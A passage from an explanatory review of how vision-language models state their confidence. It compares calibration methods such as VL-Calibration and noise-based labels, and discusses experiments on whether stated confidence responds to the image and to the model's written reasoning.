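| Two scores, no stand-in | 70.1% | 0.164 | 0.682 |
| Two scores, stand-in from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.119 | 0.723 |
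| Two scores, stand-in from masking only | 70.9% | 0.124 | 0.721 |
| Two scores, stand-in from both | 71.5% | 0.121 | 0.751 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |

When an answer is wrong, the full method also adjusts the penalty for each word of the description, making it up to 10% stronger for the words with the least visual certainty and up to 10% weaker for those with the most.

The full method reduced the original model's ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from close to chance to 0.763. This is a much larger improvement than Du and colleagues obtained by training on clean and noised images. But RLCR, which has no visual score, achieves about 80% of the drop in ECE and 70% of the rise in AUROC.

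Splitting confidence into two scores didn't help until the visual score had a target. A target made from entropy alone reduced ECE as much as one that combined entropy with masking, even though entropy doesn't test whether the words depend on the picture. The masking term mainly improved AUROC, which rose from 0.723 to 0.751 when Xiao and colleagues added it to entropy.

The result also depends on how much of the image the mask hides. With 20% hidden instead of 80%, the full method had an ECE of 0.188 and an accuracy of 65.0%, both worse than RLCR's. With everything hidden, its ECE was 0.142.

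The best evidence that the trained confidence responds to the image comes from removing the images. On DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures, the original model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70 without them. RLCR's fell from 0.94 to 0.53, and VL-Calibration's from 0.83 to 0.22. The original model stayed too confident even in this easy test, and the new training largely fixed the problem.

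### A misreading that depends on the image

The stand-in shares the weaknesses of masking described earlier. Suppose the model calls a navy cap black, with D = 1.2 and H = 0.2, which makes S 1.79. For the correct reading "The banana is yellow", D might be 0.05 and H 0.1, which makes S −0.69. In a batch with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the misreading gets a confidence target of 0.78 and the correct reading gets 0.23. Training would teach the model to be confident about the misreading and doubtful about the correct reading.

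Xiao and colleagues' review of failures fits this. Invented or misperceived visual details were the most common cause of wrong answers that the trained model gave with confidence above 0.4.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) measured how often dependence on the image goes with a correct answer in six open models. Zhang blurred the part of the image each question was about and calculated how far the model's answer distribution moved, again with the KL divergence. Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, this sensitivity had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.59 for sorting right answers from wrong ones, and it was below 0.5 in half of them. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about fine visual differences, it got 25% wrong in the most sensitive fifth of cases and 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth. Zhang suggests that what is visually salient to a model may also be harder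 for it.

Zhang's measure differs from Xiao and colleagues' D because it covers only the first word of the answer and leaves out entropy. It also worked much better in some cases. Blurring the whole image gave an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on science questions, although there were only 46 of them. However, a developer can't assume that sensitivity to the image means accuracy.

A model's confidence also doesn't show the user how much its answer depended on the relevant region of the image. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, Zhang found almost no correlation between stated confidence and this dependence (between −0.08 and +0.05 for all six models). The probability of the answer was similarly uninformative on chest X-rays. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) blacked out the region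 that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. The models had been no more confident in the correct answers that depended on this region than in their other correct answers. When they instead substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, the systems that did use images still kept about half of their correct answers.

### Using noise as the label

An earlier method takes its confidence labels from the damage done to the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, start with a question, an answer and a target confidence between 0% and 100%. A program finds the object in question, such as a steak on a plate, and adds random noise to that object alone. The number of rounds of noise is

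T = T_max · (1 − target/100)

so a target of 100% leaves the steak clear and a target of 0% buries it. The model then learns to report the target when someone asks how certain it is about the answer. Zhao and colleagues phrase this as a question about another model's answer, because models gave inflated ratings when asked about their own.

A second training stage teaches the model to prefer the target confidence to 100% minus that value, for example 80% over 20%. This works when the target is far from 50% but teaches little when it is close, because at 50% the preferred and rejected replies are the same.

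A more basic problem with the labels is that nothing guarantees the model recognises an object with 30% of the maximum noise 70% of the time. At that level, the model may easily recognise an elephant that fills the photo but fail to recognise a fork at the edge of a table. The training sensibly teaches the model to be less confident when there is more noise, but how much less is arbitrary.

The results fit that description. The model rates its confidence in each candidate answer, and the researchers count how often the right one gets the highest rating. On the hardest POPE questions, Qwen2-VL-7B's share rose from 4% to 72%. The initial 4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because the model often rated both answers the same. Calibration improved much less, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.477 to 0.395. On questions about objects' attributes, the older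 Qwen-VL's Brier score improved from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always reporting 50% confidence.

InternVL2-8B was better calibrated to begin with, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on the hardest POPE questions fell from 0.185 to 0.129. In all four models, stated confidence also moved closer to the model's internal probability for its answer. For Qwen2-VL on the attribute questions, the rank correlation between the two rose from −0.10 to 0.53.

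Calibration did not improve when Zhao and colleagues added the noise to the whole image instead of just the object. This is useful evidence because a model's confidence in what it sees has to vary within a single photo.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the confidence

Any check a model makes would appear in what it writes while it reasons, but none of these results shows whether its confidence responds to that text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using the original Qwen3-VL models and the versions trained with VL-Calibration. They conclude that stated confidence is largely independent of the reasoning, and that VL-Calibration can make it more so.

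In their first experiment, the researchers swap parts of a response. Another model writes five alternative descriptions of each image, and the researchers compare the confidence scores the tested model gives with different descriptions in place. They count confidence as unchanged if the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference from 0 to 1, is at most 0.1. With the original 4B model, swapping the description left confidence unchanged in about 40% of comparisons on mathematics problems. After training with VL-Calibration, this rose to 82–90%. Swapping the reasoning left confidence unchanged less often, in 18–23% of comparisons before training and 34–48% after.

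But the instructions for writing the alternatives call for a description that is "consistent with the image" and leads to the same answer. If the new description is as true as the old one, confidence should stay the same. Some of the alternatives probably contain mistakes, since a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, but the experiment doesn't separate those from harmless rewordings.

The comparison with VL-Calibration is also uneven because the original model gives one score and the trained model gives two, and Yang and colleagues average the change over both. If a new description shifts the visual score by 0.18 and correctly leaves the reasoning score unchanged, the average change is 0.09, which counts as no change.

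Unchanged confidence is harder to justify when the answer has been swapped. Confidence stayed the same in 58–72% of these comparisons for the original 4B model and in 78–89% after training. Equally low confidence would be right where both answers were wrong, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases.

### Hiding the reasoning

In the second experiment, Yang and colleagues let the model reason and answer, then hide some of the reasoning before the model gives its confidence. They block attention to the hidden text instead of deleting it, so all the text keeps its place in the sequence.

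Confidence fell modestly when Yang and colleagues hid 25%, 50% and then 75% of the reasoning tokens, but rose again when they hid all of them. They see this as a sign that models don't use their reasoning to set their confidence, because confidence should keep falling as more of the reasoning is hidden.

There is a simpler explanation for the curve. When three quarters of the tokens are hidden at random, the model has to judge an answer that follows fragmented text, which may well look like a failed attempt. When all of them are hidden, the input is just a picture, a question and an answer, much as when the model answers directly. The decline up to 75% suggests that the text does affect confidence.

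To put a number on the effect, they define a trajectory-grounding score, where "trajectory" means the description and reasoning that lead to an answer:

TGS-self = average of (confidence with the reasoning − confidence with all of it hidden)

Confidence here is the average of the possible scores from 0 to 10, weighted by their probabilities and divided by ten. If a model's confidence is 0.85 when it sees its reasoning and 0.80 when it doesn't, the difference is 0.05. A positive difference means seeing the reasoning raises confidence.

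### Planting one error

A second score, TGS-pair, measures whether confidence is higher for good reasoning than for bad. For 18,295 questions from ten benchmarks, a 72-billion-parameter model that knows the right answer writes a description and a line of reasoning. A smaller model then plants one error, either by changing a detail in the description, such as a count or a colour, or by adding an arithmetical or logical slip to the reasoning. For the third kind of pair, a program changes the final answer. Everything else stays the same, and

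TGS-pair = average of (confidence with the good version − confidence with the bad version)

taken over the three kinds of error.

| | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| After VL-Calibration | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

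A planted error therefore lowered confidence by only five to eight points on average. Errors in the description lowered it least, which is a problem for self-checking because the check is supposed to find visual errors.

However, a planted error in the description or the reasoning leaves the final answer correct. The original models give one number for their confidence in that answer, and that number need not fall. Their low scores on these two kinds of pair are therefore compatible with good judgement. This explanation applies less well to VL-Calibration, because Yang and colleagues use its visual score when the error is in the description, and that score should fall.

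The errors are also hard to spot. Given the image and both versions, InternVL3.5-8B, acting as a judge, identified the flawed description in 75.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models under test saw only one version at a time, which is harder. If a model noticed half of the planted errors and lowered its confidence by 20 points each time, it would score 0.10.

TGS-self fell slightly below zero after VL-Calibration, a result Yang and colleagues call "anti-grounding". For the 4B model, the 95% interval (−0.037 to 0.013) includes zero, and for the 8B model, hiding the reasoning raised confidence by less than two points. A score near zero can also arise when reasoning raises confidence in some answers and lowers it in others, as useful reasoning should, because these changes cancel out in the average.

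### After "wait, let me recheck"

The third experiment is the most directly relevant to the fourth premise. Yang and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the VL-Calibration version's. They cut the reasoning off at two points, just before each phrase and at the end of the sentence containing it. At each point, they appended the original final answer and measured the model's confidence.

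The two readings differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases with the original model and 49.0% with VL-Calibration. VL-Calibration's confidence therefore moved more often, but neither model's confidence systematically fell. In one example, a response with six such phrases ended in a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

This is good evidence that expressions of doubt aren't reflected in the confidence number. It doesn't show that confidence is unaffected by the result of a check, because the second confidence measurement is taken at the end of the sentence expressing doubt, usually before the model has rechecked anything. "Let me recheck the angle" gives no reason to lower confidence unless answers that follow such remarks are wrong more often than others. A direct test would measure confidence once the check is finished, and compare cases where the model concludes "the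 angle is 60°, as I thought" with cases where it concludes "the angle is actually 50°".

### What else the confidence could rest on

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can look calibrated by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without examining its reasoning in the particular case, and they write that this "is precisely what happens". Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because hiding the reasoning leaves the image, question and answer visible, so a model could still judge its answer by comparing it with the picture. Ignoring the written reasoning might even improve that judgement, since Welch and colleagues found that reasoning that argues for an answer can raise the answer's probability whether or not the answer is right.

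The reasoning may also leave traces outside its own text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied language models answering questions without images or written reasoning. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, an assessment of the answer formed at the token right after it, before the model had to state its confidence. When the researchers replaced the internal state at that token with one from a question where the model had been unsure, stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer had not changed. Stated confidence also reflected more than the probability of the answer's words.

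If vision-language models work in a similar way, they may form the assessment before they report it. Yang and colleagues' mask may not remove that assessment, because their description leaves it unclear whether the mask covers the answer. They say it applies to every token after the reasoning, which would include the answer, but they also describe those tokens as the ones that generate the confidence. If the model could attend to the reasoning while computing the answer's internal states, those states could still carry the reasoning's influence.

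VL-Calibration's AUROC averages 0.76 within benchmarks. Giving every question in a benchmark the same confidence would yield 0.5, so the model's confidence carries some information about individual questions and doesn't reflect only the benchmark's overall difficulty.

That information could still be only about difficulty, as with the earlier model whose confidence distinguished day from dusk but not one dusk photo from another. If a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions and 50% of 50 hard ones right, and reports those figures as its confidence, its AUROC is 0.74, almost as high as VL-Calibration's. To find out whether confidence reflects more than difficulty, a tester could ask the same question about the same image many times and see whether confidence is higher on the correct attempts. If it reflects only difficulty, the AUROC on this test would be 0.5.

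Most of the ten benchmarks are mathematical, and VL-Calibration's advantage also shrinks on other kinds of questions. Yang and colleagues added GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. On it, the trained 4B model did worse than the original on both AUROC (0.614 versus 0.624) and ECE (0.223 versus 0.200). With the 8B model, ECE improved from 0.338 to 0.246, but AUROC again fell slightly. If the training had taught the models to recognise when they had misread a picture, one would expect better results on ordinary photographs.

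### A reading or a witness's word

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that all the tests so far make a category error by treating stated confidence as a measurement. The probability a model assigns to its answer is like an instrument reading, and comparing it with outcomes is the right way to test it. But "I'm 95% sure" is an assertion to someone who may rely on it, and people judge assertions by the speaker's reasons and how she responds to objections. When a vision-language model makes an assertion about a picture, it is in the position of an eyewitness, whose right to be believed depends on what she saw.

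The paper derives three norms from this. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, the philosophical term for information that undermines a reason for believing something. For example, a witness who learns that the street lamp was orange should be less sure that the car was red. The second is that confidence should match the reasons given for it. A witness who says the licence plate was blurred and then claims certainty about its last digit breaks this norm. The third is that confidence should be coherent across images and words.

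As an illustration, the paper tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, on 30 image-classification items. The tests add noise to the images, cover parts of them, challenge the model's answers in words, and apply "empty pressure" (pushback without evidence). The model gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale while the evidence it cited got weaker.

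Testing a witness with counter-evidence is a good idea, and average calibration can't replace it, as Model A's constant 80% showed. Yang and colleagues ask whether confidence matches the reasons given, and that question matters for the same reason, even though their experiments only partly answer it.

Calibration may still be a suitable test for an assertion. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is also making an assertion that people may rely on, and Brier introduced his score in 1950 to verify such forecasts. Similarly, someone deciding whether to believe an eyewitness would want to know how often she is right when she says she is certain.

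Applying the testimonial norms also requires calibration, to determine how far confidence should move. If a model is still 97% accurate on mildly noisy images, its confidence should stay near the top of the scale, however much worse the images look. In Ferdous's food test, Qwen2-VL-2B's nearly constant confidence was roughly right for every kind of damage except severe darkness. We can't call Claude's steady confidence a failure without knowing its error rate on the damaged images, and 30 items are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

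A model's stated reasons can also come from a language prior rather than the image. If it mentions a dark brim and a stitched logo because caps usually have them, its confidence can still match those reasons perfectly.

Some models rarely state their confidence, even when asked. Ferdous tried three prompts on SmolVLM, another small open model, and even the best of them produced a readable confidence figure for only one of five photos. For the rest, the model gave only bare answers such as "Pho." The probability it assigned to its words still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance on most kinds of damaged photo, so a developer could use that probability when the model states no confidence. In severe darkness, however, the AUROC was only 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5. For Qwen2-VL-2B, rescaling the confidence with a setting fitted to clean photos raised the calibration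 error in the dark from 0.650 to 0.756.

A tester can apply both standards by measuring accuracy and stated confidence for each version of the same photo. Covering half the cap should lower confidence by as much as it lowers accuracy. Asking "Are you sure?" adds no evidence about the cap, so a model that becomes less confident in response is deferring to the user.
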